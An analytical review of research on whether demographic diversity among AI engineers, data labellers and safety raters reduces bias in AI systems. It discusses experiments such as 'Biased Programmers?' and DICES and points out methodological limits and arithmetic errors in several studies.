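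*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared the responses of a representative sample of 743 Americans with those of 755 online crowdworkers and 175 people who work on AI. Respondents chose the five most important of 12 values, such as fairness, privacy and safety. They also rated values in four situations, such as a bank predicting who will repay a loan, and said which value should take priority when two conflicted.

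AI practitioners considered these values less important overall than the public did, while women and Black respondents considered them more important than other respondents did. Both results fit the idea that practitioners' priorities differ from the public's because the profession is unrepresentative. But practitioners prioritised fairness more often than the public, who put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. A workforce whose priorities matched the public's could therefore be worse at reducing bias between groups, though it might be better at protecting privacy or safety.

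Jakesch and colleagues found that liberals prioritised fairness more than others did. They were also surprised that people who reported experiences of discrimination did not. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey about bail decisions, again found that politics mattered more than demographics. Ratings of how fairly an algorithm used information rose by about 0.24 points on a seven-point scale with each step from liberal towards conservative. Differences by gender and race were under 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

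Whether gender affects what people consider fair seems to depend on the question. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it summarises research in this area as showing that age, gender and cultural background "significantly influence" views of fairness. The results on politics strengthen Peters's case for political diversity, and the result on discrimination fits standpoint theorists' view that experience alone does not produce insight. None of these surveys shows how people behave at work, where supporting fairness may mean missing a deadline or annoying a client.

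Medicine offers better evidence that background affects what people choose to work on. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite research showing that female, Black and Latino doctors are more likely to serve communities that the health system has neglected. They also cite findings that Black men are more likely to agree to preventive care when their doctor is Black. Obermeyer and colleagues mention a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor and found that they accepted more of the recommended care from Black doctors. That result may be due more to patients' trust than to doctors' priorities.

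The comparison with AI is loose. Doctors have some choice about where they practise, and doctoral students can often pick their topics, but an engineer who joins a team building loan software usually can't decide to build something for a neglected neighbourhood instead. If AI workers' backgrounds do affect which problems they want to solve, the effect should be greatest among founders, senior researchers and others who choose their own projects.

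### An experiment with loan software

One experiment comes closer than any survey to testing whether a team's makeup changes what it decides to build. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computing students to work in pairs on a fictional bank's AI system for approving loans. Each pair had about an hour to discuss 24 proposed features and rate them from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority).

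Eight of the features promoted equal treatment, eight could lead to discrimination, and eight had nothing to do with fairness. One of the unfair features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The students didn't know the categories, which three reviewers from software engineering, human-computer interaction and the social sciences had agreed on beforehand.

The researchers formed the pairs at random and asked about identity afterwards, on private forms. Thirteen pairs had at least one LGBTQ member, and 14 had none. The figures in the table are averages per pair.

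| Measure | Pairs with an LGBTQ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rated 1 (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features rated 4 (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Combined score (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Unfair features rated 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fair features rated 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Errors, as published | 2.15 | 2.29 |
| Errors, calculated from the rows above | 2.23 | 2.21 |

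Pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected nearly one more unfair feature out of eight than the other pairs did, the result that best supports the claim about diversity. However, they gave top priority to fewer of the fair features, by about half a feature. On the combined score, they reached 43.3 per cent of the maximum and the other pairs reached 40.6 per cent, a gap of about 2.6 percentage points. The other pairs would have closed this gap with six more correct ratings out of the 224 they gave to features related to fairness.

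Magalhães and colleagues also report that pairs with an LGBTQ member made slightly fewer errors, meaning fair features rated 1 or unfair features rated 4, but the rest of their table does not support this. Each pair rated 16 features related to fairness, so the number of errors should be 16 minus the combined score and the number of ratings of 2 or 3. This is 16 − 6.92 − 1.31 − 5.54 = 2.23 for pairs with an LGBTQ member and 16 − 6.50 − 2.29 − 5.00 = 2.21 for the others.

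The published figures for the pairs with an LGBTQ member add up to about one rating too few, but one of those pairs could have skipped a feature. The figures for the other pairs add up to one rating more than those pairs could have given, which a skipped feature can't explain. Correcting the mistake removes the reported advantage.

The two groups may have differed more in how strictly they rated features than in how much they cared about fairness. Pairs with an LGBTQ member gave fewer top ratings to fair features and more bottom ratings to unfair ones, as stricter raters would. Their ratings of the eight unrelated features could test this explanation, but the published results omit them. Magalhães and colleagues interpret the results more favorably to pairs with an LGBTQ member. They describe these pairs' middling ratings of fair features as careful consideration, but other pairs' middling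 ratings of unfair features as hesitation.

The written explanations offer some evidence that the pairs' concerns differed. Pairs with an LGBTQ member wrote more about inclusion, while the others wrote more about the project's value and legal limits. But the contrast was far from complete. One pair with an LGBTQ member said it had considered the bank's profits, and one without said it had been guided by respect for human rights.

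The pairs were formed at random, but this is not a randomised test of diversity, because the two groups still contained different people, who may also have differed in gender, race or class. The researchers asked about all of these traits, as well as disability and neurodivergence, and chose to analyse sexual orientation because it split the pairs into groups of similar size. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves readers without the results for the other traits, some of which might have shown the opposite.

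A pair with two LGBTQ members also counted as diverse, so the study used a normic concept of diversity, which measures departure from a social norm. Since the forms were private, some students may not have known that their partner was LGBTQ. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether visible differences make people explain themselves more carefully.

Magalhães and colleagues describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant", but they ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. They say their results show tendencies for others to check and should not be generalised statistically. The paper's title claims much more. "Promotes" is a causal claim, which this design cannot establish, and "software fairness" suggests that the study measured software, when the students only ranked ideas for it. A more accurate title would say that student pairs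 with an LGBTQ member rejected more unfair features and prioritised fewer fair ones.

A company might also get the benefit cheaply, without hiring anyone, by giving its developers descriptions of imagined users. Ayoola, one of the experiment's researchers, and others had reported in earlier work that such descriptions led developers to give antisocial features lower priority, and the experiment borrowed its approach from that work. An experiment that varied both the descriptions and the makeup of the teams could show whether diversity has an effect beyond that of the descriptions.

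### What AI professionals believe

Unlike the experiment with students, *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) covers real projects. It reports interviews with 25 people who worked on four AI projects at one software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects were a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, a use of language models in education, and face recognition for a cosmetics company. Two of the three researchers also worked on the loan experiment, so the studies aren't fully independent.

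The researchers grouped the answers into six ways diversity was supposed to help: bringing in perspectives that reveal bias, encouraging empathy, drawing attention to systemic discrimination, making decisions more inclusive, supplying expertise for complicated problems, and acting as a general safeguard.

Many answers were predictions about teams that the participants had not described working in. One participant said that if a team were entirely white, "there might not be someone with the sensitivity to notice" racial bias. Such answers repeat the general claim about diversity and show that it is popular among these professionals, but they may believe it without having seen evidence for it.

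In other answers, several participants said that a deaf colleague's presence had led the team to rethink how people would interact with the product. One said that working with someone from the deaf community "completely changed the way we worked". Another said the team had revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

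The account of the deaf colleague is good evidence that a particular person can change a design. But the case is unusually favourable, because experience of deafness is directly relevant to a product for deaf people. A deaf engineer on the oil and gas project might not have had a similar effect. The team could perhaps have learned the same things from deaf users, although one participant thought doing without deaf people in the process would have taken a lot of effort and money.

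Nobody in the study mentioned conflict, slow decisions or any other drawback of diversity, which is surprising because other research often finds them. The researchers suggest that their methods may explain this. They asked how diversity helps to identify and reduce bias, which invites positive answers, and the interviewer knew who the participants were. They also recruited people through convenience sampling and personal referrals, so employees who doubted the value of diversity may have been less likely to take part.

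The reported interview lengths also don't match the total recording time. According to the paper, each interview lasted between 23 and 42 minutes, and three of the 25 participants answered in writing. Even at the shortest length, the other 22 interviews would take more than eight hours, but the paper reports only 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings. This makes it harder to tell how much material the conclusions are based on, though it doesn't mean the quotations are false.

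De Souza Santos and colleagues did not measure bias in any of the four systems, so the interviews cannot show whether the changes participants described made the products fairer. The team could have checked the revised dataset fairly simply by training the face-recognition model on the old and new versions and comparing its errors on people with vitiligo.

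## Engineers' identity and the bias of their models

An experiment at Columbia University measured the bias of working programs, which none of the studies of team decisions did. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics scores, then compared the predictions with the real scores. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of ethnic minorities or people with less implicit bias wrote less biased code.

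They also found that men's programs tended to make the same errors as each other, so combining a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions than combining two men's. This seems to support the claim that diverse teams build less biased AI, while the first result seems to count against it, but both are weaker evidence than they appear.

### How the experiment worked

The data came from an international survey of adult skills run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each engineer received mathematics test scores for a sample of adults, along with biographical details of the kind found on a job application. The engineer had to write a program that predicted the scores from those details and apply it to 20,000 people outside the sample. Employers that screen applicants automatically make much the same kind of prediction.

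About 80 per cent of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, though 31 per cent had been software engineers at a household-name company. The others were freelancers hired online, who averaged 3.9 years of experience.

The published count of freelancers is inconsistent. Cowgill and colleagues write that they recruited 60, or 20 per cent of the total, but 60 out of 400 is 15 per cent. The 8.2 million predictions, at 20,000 per engineer, imply about 410 engineers, and 20 per cent of those would be 82. In the trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had planned for 200 freelancers and 264 students. The discrepancy hardly affects the main results, but experienced professionals made up a much smaller part of the experiment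 than planned.

The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions.

| Condition | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and advice | Unrepresentative | The same reminder, plus a plain-language guide to correcting the data |

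The registration calls the unrepresentative data a "dataset of convenience" with a bias against women, containing people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Suppose women score 250 on average, but the sample omits many of the best, so the women in it average 240. A program that learns from this sample will tend to score women about 10 points too low unless the engineer corrects for the missing people. The guide explained ways to do this, such as giving more weight to the kinds of people the sample underrepresents.

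Within each condition, the researchers also varied the rewards at random. They assigned each student one of two accuracy levels needed to pass and one of two amounts of extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The researchers tested every program on the same representative group, regardless of its training data.

Cowgill and colleagues looked for bias in two ways. They ran a program twice on the same person, changing only the recorded gender, and they compared predictions with real scores. If the prediction changes in the first test, the program is using gender itself to predict scores. This test can miss indirect bias. For example, a program that doesn't use gender but underrates part-time workers would pass, even if most part-time workers were women. The second test would detect this bias because the program's predictions for women would be too low on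 average.

### Data, effort and advice

Unrepresentative data caused most of the bias. Engineers with better data produced less biased programs, and about a third of the benefit came from their extra effort. They worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards, probably because an hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

The experiment did not test biased data and biased programmers on quite equal terms. The researchers chose how badly to distort the data, and a milder distortion would presumably have caused a smaller share of the bias. They could assign data at random but not gender or race, so for those they could only compare the engineers who took part. They also supplied the data, so the experiment left out the person who, at a company, decides which data to collect and whether they are good enough.

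The reminder made programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. The difference is easiest to see in the measure of accuracy the engineers had to work with, mean squared error. This is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and real scores, and it has two parts:

|mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors|

The average error for women shows whether the program scores them too high or too low as a group, and the variance shows how widely its errors scatter around that average. Suppose a program scores women 5 points too low on average and its errors have a variance of 100. Its mean squared error for women is 5² + 100 = 125. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the variance falls to 80, the mean squared error falls to 105. The program is more accurate, but it still scores women 5 points too low. A company that monitored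 only accuracy could mistakenly conclude that the reminder had fixed the bias.

Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those who received it didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The engineers who followed the guide may already have been more skilled, so the guide may not fully explain their results.

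### No difference by identity

Cowgill and colleagues also gave the engineers an implicit association test about gender and careers. The test measures how readily people associate men with work and women with family by timing them as they sort words. The researchers found no evidence that engineers who showed less bias on the test wrote less biased code, or that women or members of minorities did.

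The evidence is better for gender than for race. Women made up 29 per cent of the engineers, or about 120 people, so a large difference between women and men would probably have shown up. Only about 5 per cent were Black or Latino, roughly 20 people or five in each condition, so even a large difference by race could have been missed.

It is hard to say how big a difference the experiment could have missed. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page workshop summary gives no effect sizes or margins of error for these comparisons, and the registration leaves the smallest effect the trial could detect blank. The experiment has apparently not become a journal article, since Cowgill's CV lists it only as a 2020 conference paper (Cowgill, 2026).

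### Why shared errors matter

The engineers worked alone, but the researchers simulated teams by averaging two engineers' predictions for each person. When two programs make different mistakes, averaging cancels some of them out. Two men's programs were more likely than a man's and a woman's to score the same people too high or too low. Women's programs were as accurate as men's, so pairing a man's program with a woman's improved the predictions more than pairing it with another man's.

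Suppose two programs have the same error variance, V, and a correlation of r between their errors. The variance of the averaged errors is:

|(V + V + 2rV) / 4 = V(1 + r) / 2|

The table applies this formula to two programs that each have a variance of 100 and score women 5 points too low. The figures are illustrative, since the summary doesn't report the actual correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average | Average error for women | Mean squared error for women |
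|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (identical errors) | 100 | −5 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 95 | −5 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 80 | −5 | 105 |
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 50 | −5 | 75 |

If the correlation is 0.9 for two men and 0.6 for a man and a woman, the variance is 95 for the two men and 80 for the mixed pair, so the mixed pair is more accurate. But the bias in the third column stays at −5, because averaging doesn't reduce a bias that both programs share.

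Averaging two programs' scores can reduce a bias that the programs don't share. If one program scores women 5 points too low and the other scores them 1 point too low, the average is 3 points too low. If the second scores them 5 points too high, the bias disappears. For mixed pairs to be less biased than pairs of men, women's programs would have to be less biased than men's, or biased in the opposite direction. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women's programs were less biased, and they reported no sign of an opposite bias. In three of the four conditions, every engineer used training data skewed against women, so a shared bias is more likely.

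Cowgill and colleagues say a mixed pair combines "uncorrelated information". If that were literally true, the variance would halve, as in the bottom row. But programs that learn from the same data usually share some errors, so the real gain was probably smaller. The public part of the registration mentions comparing men's and women's programs but not correlations between their errors, so the finding may have come from a later analysis and is worth repeating before anyone relies on it.

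The gain also doesn't require a mixed team that works together. The participants didn't discuss anything, and the researchers did the averaging afterwards. A company could try to get the same benefit by having one engineer build two programs with different methods, although the experiment can't show whether that would work as well.

### How others have read the result

In December 2020 the technology news site VentureBeat covered the experiment under a headline it later corrected for misinterpreting the findings. The article's web address still contains the original claim that "white men are the worst at reducing AI bias", but Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that white men's code was more biased than anyone else's.

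The corrected article is better, but it still concludes that more diverse teams will reduce the chance of "compounding biases". Averaging two programs with the same bias doesn't compound it. For example, two errors of 5 points average to 5. The article also reports that individual engineers were "more or less equally biased", which is a stronger claim than failing to find a difference. It then suggests that women in computing feel pressure to be perfect, and cites surveys about their confidence. The experiment didn't test whether pressure or confidence explained the pattern of errors.

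A library of resources on inclusive data still lists We Count's article under a title that begins "Study Finds Diversity in Data Science Teams Is Key" and goes on to mention reducing algorithmic bias. Someone who read only the title would not learn that the experiment found the training data to be the main problem, or that it involved no teams.

Stinson and Vlaad read the study more carefully and acknowledge that female and minority engineers did not write less biased code. But they write that different demographic groups "exhibit different biases", and conclude that a mixed team avoids bias because its members' biases don't all coincide. The study found that engineers in the same group made correlated errors, which doesn't show that the groups have different biases. Two men's programs can be wrong about the same individuals without being more biased against women than a woman's program.

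They could be right in a narrower sense. Errors may follow patterns unrelated to the gender of the person being scored. If men's programs overrated people in technical jobs by 6 points and women's programs rated them correctly, averaging one of each would overrate them by only 3 points, which would be fairer to everyone else. Errors like these could produce the correlations that Cowgill and colleagues observed, but their summary doesn't describe such a pattern.

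Stinson and Vlaad also suggest that the result could support egalitarian diversity, an even spread of people across groups. Whether it does depends on how similar women's errors are to one another, which the summary doesn't report. If the correlation were 0.9 for two men, 0.6 for a mixed pair and 0.5 for two women, the two women would do best, with a variance of 75, even though their pair has no gender diversity in the egalitarian sense.

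### A fixed task done alone

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga had this experiment in mind when they warned against drawing broad conclusions from engineers who work alone on a task that others have defined. The researchers who ran it had already decided what to predict, how to measure accuracy and which facts about people the programs could use. They had also disguised the names of those facts. This left little room for the cognitive pathway and, because the engineers didn't discuss the task, none for the information elaboration pathway.

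The disguised names are an especially serious limitation. An engineer who can't tell which column records gender will struggle to notice that a program treats women unfairly, however much she knows about discrimination. Even an engineer with a well-developed standpoint would have had very little to apply it to, so the result gives only weak support to another conclusion Stinson and Vlaad draw from it, that people don't gain a standpoint automatically by belonging to a group.

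Because of these limits, the experiment might have found no effect even if diversity works. But the limits aren't evidence that diversity works, since the result would have been the same if engineers' identity never mattered. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also concede that many real engineers work under similar conditions, with no say in the problem or the main design choices. The result is directly relevant to those jobs. It gives a company no reason to expect less biased models if it hires more women to build models to a fixed specification and changes nothing else.

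A company could also give such engineers representative data, which reduced bias in the experiment whoever the engineers were. But engineers often need a manager's approval to get better data, so this remedy may depend on the manager.

### Attitudes and intentions

Attitudes might predict who writes fairer code, even if demographic traits don't. In *'It wasn't me'*, Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024) tested whether programmers' intentions to correct bias depend on their attitudes and on what they hear about their responsibilities. They recruited 263 programmers living in the United States for a five-minute online survey.

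Each participant read one of two short texts, randomly assigned. According to one, leading experts see programmers' work as technical and bias as the responsibility of specialised teams, companies and governments. According to the other, experts think programmers share responsibility for preventing bias. Participants then rated nine statements about what they would do, such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

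They also completed a four-item questionnaire on social dominance orientation, the extent to which a person accepts inequality between social groups. The researchers split the sample at the median score. The table shows the average intention to correct bias.

| Programmers | Text denying responsibility | Text affirming responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| More accepting of inequality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
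| Less accepting of inequality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

Which version of the text programmers read made a big difference to those who were more accepting of inequality, but almost none to the others, who intended to correct bias either way. The researchers conclude that appeals to social responsibility work best on the people least inclined to act.

However, there was no neutral text for comparison, so it's possible that the appeal didn't raise anyone's intentions and the other text lowered them, by telling people who didn't much want to deal with bias that experts agreed with them. Participants also filled in the questionnaire on inequality after reading their text, so the text could have influenced their answers and therefore which half of the sample they were put in. Some people may also have given the answer that seemed correct, because they had just read that experts expect programmers to act.

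Women were less accepting of inequality than men, averaging 2.00 compared with 3.19 on a seven-point scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be less accepting of inequality than a randomly chosen man about 70 per cent of the time. Hiring more women might therefore shift a team's attitudes, but gender does not reliably predict any one person's views. The effect of the texts did not differ significantly between women and men, but with only 59 women in the sample, the study could have missed a modest difference.

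Román Almánzar and colleagues measured what programmers said they would do, not what they built. The Columbia experiment came closest to testing whether such intentions change what engineers build, because it reminded engineers about bias and then examined their code. Their programs became more accurate but not much less biased. Most of those who also received instructions for correcting the data failed to follow them. Good intentions may well be necessary for correcting bias, but engineers also need the knowledge and time to do it.

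### When AI writes the code

The Columbia engineers wrote their own programs in 2019, whereas AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Some of the results should therefore apply to current AI development better than others.

The finding about data will probably apply, at least in part, when AI systems build the models. An AI system that trains a model on a sample with too few high-scoring women has the same problem as a human engineer. It may be more likely than the engineer to check for gaps in the data, but it can't recover information about people nobody surveyed, and it may not know which people the sample was supposed to represent.

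The finding about technical advice looks more dated. Most engineers didn't follow the guide, perhaps because it was difficult or took too long. Today an engineer can ask an AI assistant to reweight a dataset and have working code within minutes. The effect of better data on engineers' effort may also shrink when an extra hour of work is so easy. Somebody still has to ask for the correction and decide whether the result is acceptable.

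That leaves people with more of the choices the Columbia researchers made in advance, such as what to predict and how to judge success. The experiment did not test whether an engineer's background affects those choices.

Using AI to write programs could change the finding about correlated errors the most. If a man and a woman both give the task to the same AI model, their programs may share most of their errors. In the illustrative figures, raising the correlation between their errors from 0.6 to 0.9 would eliminate the mixed pair's advantage. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) hints that this could happen. It studied 84 graduate students who built websites by telling an AI what they wanted, and compared 73 of the finished homepages for similarity. It argues that working this way makes individuals more creative but reduces variety across the group.

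The students' websites looked similar, but that doesn't show that engineers who share an AI assistant would build models with similar prediction errors, and the students were all on the same course. If sharing an assistant does make errors more alike, a company that wants independent errors might gain more from using two different assistants than from having two engineers use the same one. Researchers could test this by repeating the Columbia experiment and randomly giving some pairs of engineers the same assistant and others different ones.

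## Who labels the data and tests the system

The engineers in the Columbia experiment had to use the data they received, even though that data caused most of the bias. People who label data have a more direct influence, because they mark comments as hateful or harmless, for example, and a model learns to imitate their answers. Chatbots learn in a similar way. Raters score or compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

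Labeling data is the most direct way for a worker to influence a system, because the worker doesn't have to persuade a manager or speak up in a meeting. But diverse labelers can change the model only if people from different groups give different labels and combining the labels doesn't erase those differences.

### How majority voting removes a minority view

Most labelling projects collect three to five judgements per item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). A common way to combine them is to keep the answer that most people gave.

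Suppose a comment contains an insult that members of a minority recognise at once but that sounds harmless to most other people. Five labelers read it, one of whom belongs to the minority. She and one colleague mark it as hateful, and the other three as harmless. The final label is "harmless", and the engineers who receive it can't tell that the vote was three to two.

Suppose the company has thousands of comments like this one, and 80 per cent of labelers from the minority consider such a comment hateful, compared with 20 per cent of other labelers. The company draws five labelers at random for each comment, and the model flags a comment if it estimates at least a 50 per cent chance that the label is "hateful". The table shows the results for different pools of labelers. All the numbers are invented.

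| Minority share of the pool | Individual judgements of "hateful" | Comments with the label "hateful" | What the model does with such comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6% | Flags none |
| One in five | 32% | 19% | Flags none |
| Half | 50% | 50% | Could go either way |
| Everyone | 80% | 94% | Flags all |

In the second row, the pool matches a population in which one person in five belongs to the minority. That diversity triples the share of comments labeled "hateful", from 6 to 19 per cent, but doesn't change the model's decisions. The model learns that about four in five of these comments are harmless, so it lets them all through. Paying for more labelers from the same pool makes matters worse, because the share labeled "hateful" falls from 24 per cent with three labelers per comment to 19 per cent with five.

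The company could instead train the model to predict the share of votes. The model would then score these comments at about 32 per cent with the mixed pool and 20 per cent with the uniform one. If the company flagged everything above 30 per cent, it would flag these comments only with the mixed pool. But the lower threshold would also catch comments that a third of people dislike for some other reason. Another option is to give more weight to labelers from the group a comment is about, but someone would have to decide whose judgement should count for more.

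### Identity, beliefs and offensive language

The example assumed a large gap between groups. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured such gaps by asking 641 Americans, 85 per cent of them White and 13 per cent Black, to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained swearing, and five were ordinary messages in African American English, a group of dialects that software often mistakes for abuse. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs.

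The table gives the correlation between each characteristic and ratings of the five hostile posts. Sap and colleagues reported the gaps by gender and race in standard deviations (d). To make them comparable with the rest, the table shows them as correlations, calculated with the formula r = d / √(d² + 4), which assumes groups of equal size.

| Characteristic of the rater | Rated posts as offensive | Rated posts as racist |
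|---|---|---|
| Scores higher on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Believes that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Is conservative, not liberal | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Is a woman, not a man | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Is Black, not White | 0.15 | Not significant |

Beliefs predicted the ratings much better than race or gender did. The top row probably exaggerates the difference, because the scale of racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the five posts said that anti-Black racism was no big deal. People who agreed with that post would see little wrong with it and also score high on the scale. This problem applies less to politics, which was still more strongly linked to the ratings than race was.

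The researchers were surprised that Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Hiring Black labelers may therefore do little to stop software from mistaking the dialect for abuse. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting labelers who speak or understand the dialect, or telling labelers that its features are not offensive in themselves.

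They also compared their participants' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used program for detecting toxic comments. On the hostile posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The comparison was a pilot, and they did not examine who had labeled the program's training data, so it can't show that the labelers caused the pattern.

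Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that the right kind of diversity depends on the labelling task. Abusive terms in Spanish vary from country to country, so a project covering many countries might want a representative pool of labelers and might assign each comment to someone who knows the local dialect. Assignment matters because, if labelers come equally from ten countries and the project assigns comments at random, only about one comment in ten will reach a labeler from its author's country. For insults that the majority no longer notices, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga think a normic approach, which includes more labelers from the groups under attack, may work better.

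### Ratings of chatbot safety

The DICES project collected enough ratings to compare groups on the same material. Aroyo and colleagues took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, and recruited a pool of American raters balanced by race and age. After they removed careless raters, 104 remained, each of whom had rated all 350 conversations. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" to any kind of harm counted as a rating of "unsafe".

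In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied that it would be there when the user returned. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70 per cent of the 23 Black raters considered this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. If a company drew five raters at random from the White group, the chance that most of them would consider it unsafe would be about 25 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent for five from the Black group.

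Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so the gap is unlikely to be typical. They also analysed a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. Neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on ratings, but some combinations did. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe. East Asian women's odds of rating a conversation "unsafe" were about half those of White men. A company that balanced its raters by race and gender separately could miss these differences.

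Taking combinations of demographic traits into account improved the predictions only slightly. In the model, raters' demographic traits and the phase of data collection accounted for 29.7 per cent of the variation in ratings, up from 28.1 per cent without the combinations. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous raters, so the estimates for them are uncertain.

A diverse crowd may also be more lenient than specialists. For each of the 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict with the label from a company safety expert. The two disagreed on 34 per cent of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30 per cent of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. The experts write the rating guidelines, so their labels reflect company policy and don't show who was right. But if a company had replaced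 its experts with a majority vote of this crowd, it would have approved many more of these conversations.

Aroyo and colleagues cite research by Goyal and others, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from raters in neither group, and that such differences can affect how well models trained on their labels perform.

### Why groups predict individuals poorly

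We may learn little about any one person from a difference between group averages. Among the 48 Black and White raters of the lynching conversation, 25 called it unsafe, so guessing "unsafe" for all of them would be right 52 per cent of the time. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and the opposite for every White rater would be right only 67 per cent of the time, even though the conversation divided the two groups sharply.

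The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested how much demographic traits add to predictions of individual labels. The researchers compared three models, using 111,780 judgements by 5,002 Americans of whether online comments were toxic. The first model learned each person's labelling habits from their earlier labels. The second also learned what people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation had in common. The third was the same as the second, except that the researchers shuffled people between the groups at random.

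The second model did no better than the other two, though it should have beaten them if demographic traits were informative. For women, the models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on a 0-to-100 measure of accuracy, and the model with shuffled groups scored highest. None of the differences was statistically significant.

This was a demanding test because every model already had examples of each person's labeling. Demographic traits could still help predict how a new labeler will rate comments. The comments also covered all kinds of toxicity, while identity seems to matter most when the material is about the labeler's own group. For example, Orlikowski and colleagues note that LGBTQ people tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others do.

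The result is still a reason not to hire one labeler to speak for a group. With the invented figures from earlier, a single labeler from the minority would miss the insult 20 per cent of the time. A company that wants to know what a group thinks should ask several members of that group and record their answers separately.

### Preferences across countries

Labelling abuse seems to have right answers, but people who rate chatbots often just say which reply they prefer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones. At the start of each conversation, participants scored up to four competing answers.

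The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so chance may explain some of these shifts.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated a company choosing between models. They let different groups of participants pick the model they rated highest, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. In the American sample, 100 randomly chosen men tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by 100 people from a representative sample. Models picked by 100 White people suited the whole population slightly better than those picked by a representative group, but suited people who weren't White less well.

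An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 75 per cent of a population is White and rates model A 70 and model B 66 on average, while everyone else rates A 60 and B 70. The overall averages are 67.5 for A and 67 for B. A representative group of 100 will find the two nearly tied and sometimes pick B. An all-White group will pick A almost every time. That raises the overall average a little, so a company that looks only at average satisfaction would not notice that the other 25 per cent of people have a model they like much less than B.

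No choice of raters would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite out of four. The study included only English speakers. The simulation was used to choose between finished models, so it doesn't show how training on each group's ratings would have changed them.

### Letting labelers talk to each other

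Labelers usually work alone, which rules out the information elaboration pathway. In *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2020) tested whether discussion between people with different perspectives would reduce bias. The perspectives were based on trained skills in one experiment and political values in the other, not race or gender.

In the first experiment, workers learned to tell apart two styles of computer-generated faces, which differed in both skin colour and hair colour. The researchers randomly gave each worker examples that drew attention to one feature or the other. Of the 392 workers who gave usable answers, 116 then worked alone. The rest formed 60 mixed pairs, whose members had different training, and 78 pairs whose members had the same training. Pairs could discuss each item for up to two minutes before each person gave a final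 answer. Mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). They did no better than pairs with the same training (p = 0.956).

In the second experiment, 331 liberals and conservatives judged whether political statements were fact or opinion. People tend to count statements that suit their own side as facts. Neither kind of pair did significantly better than people who worked alone (p = 0.193).

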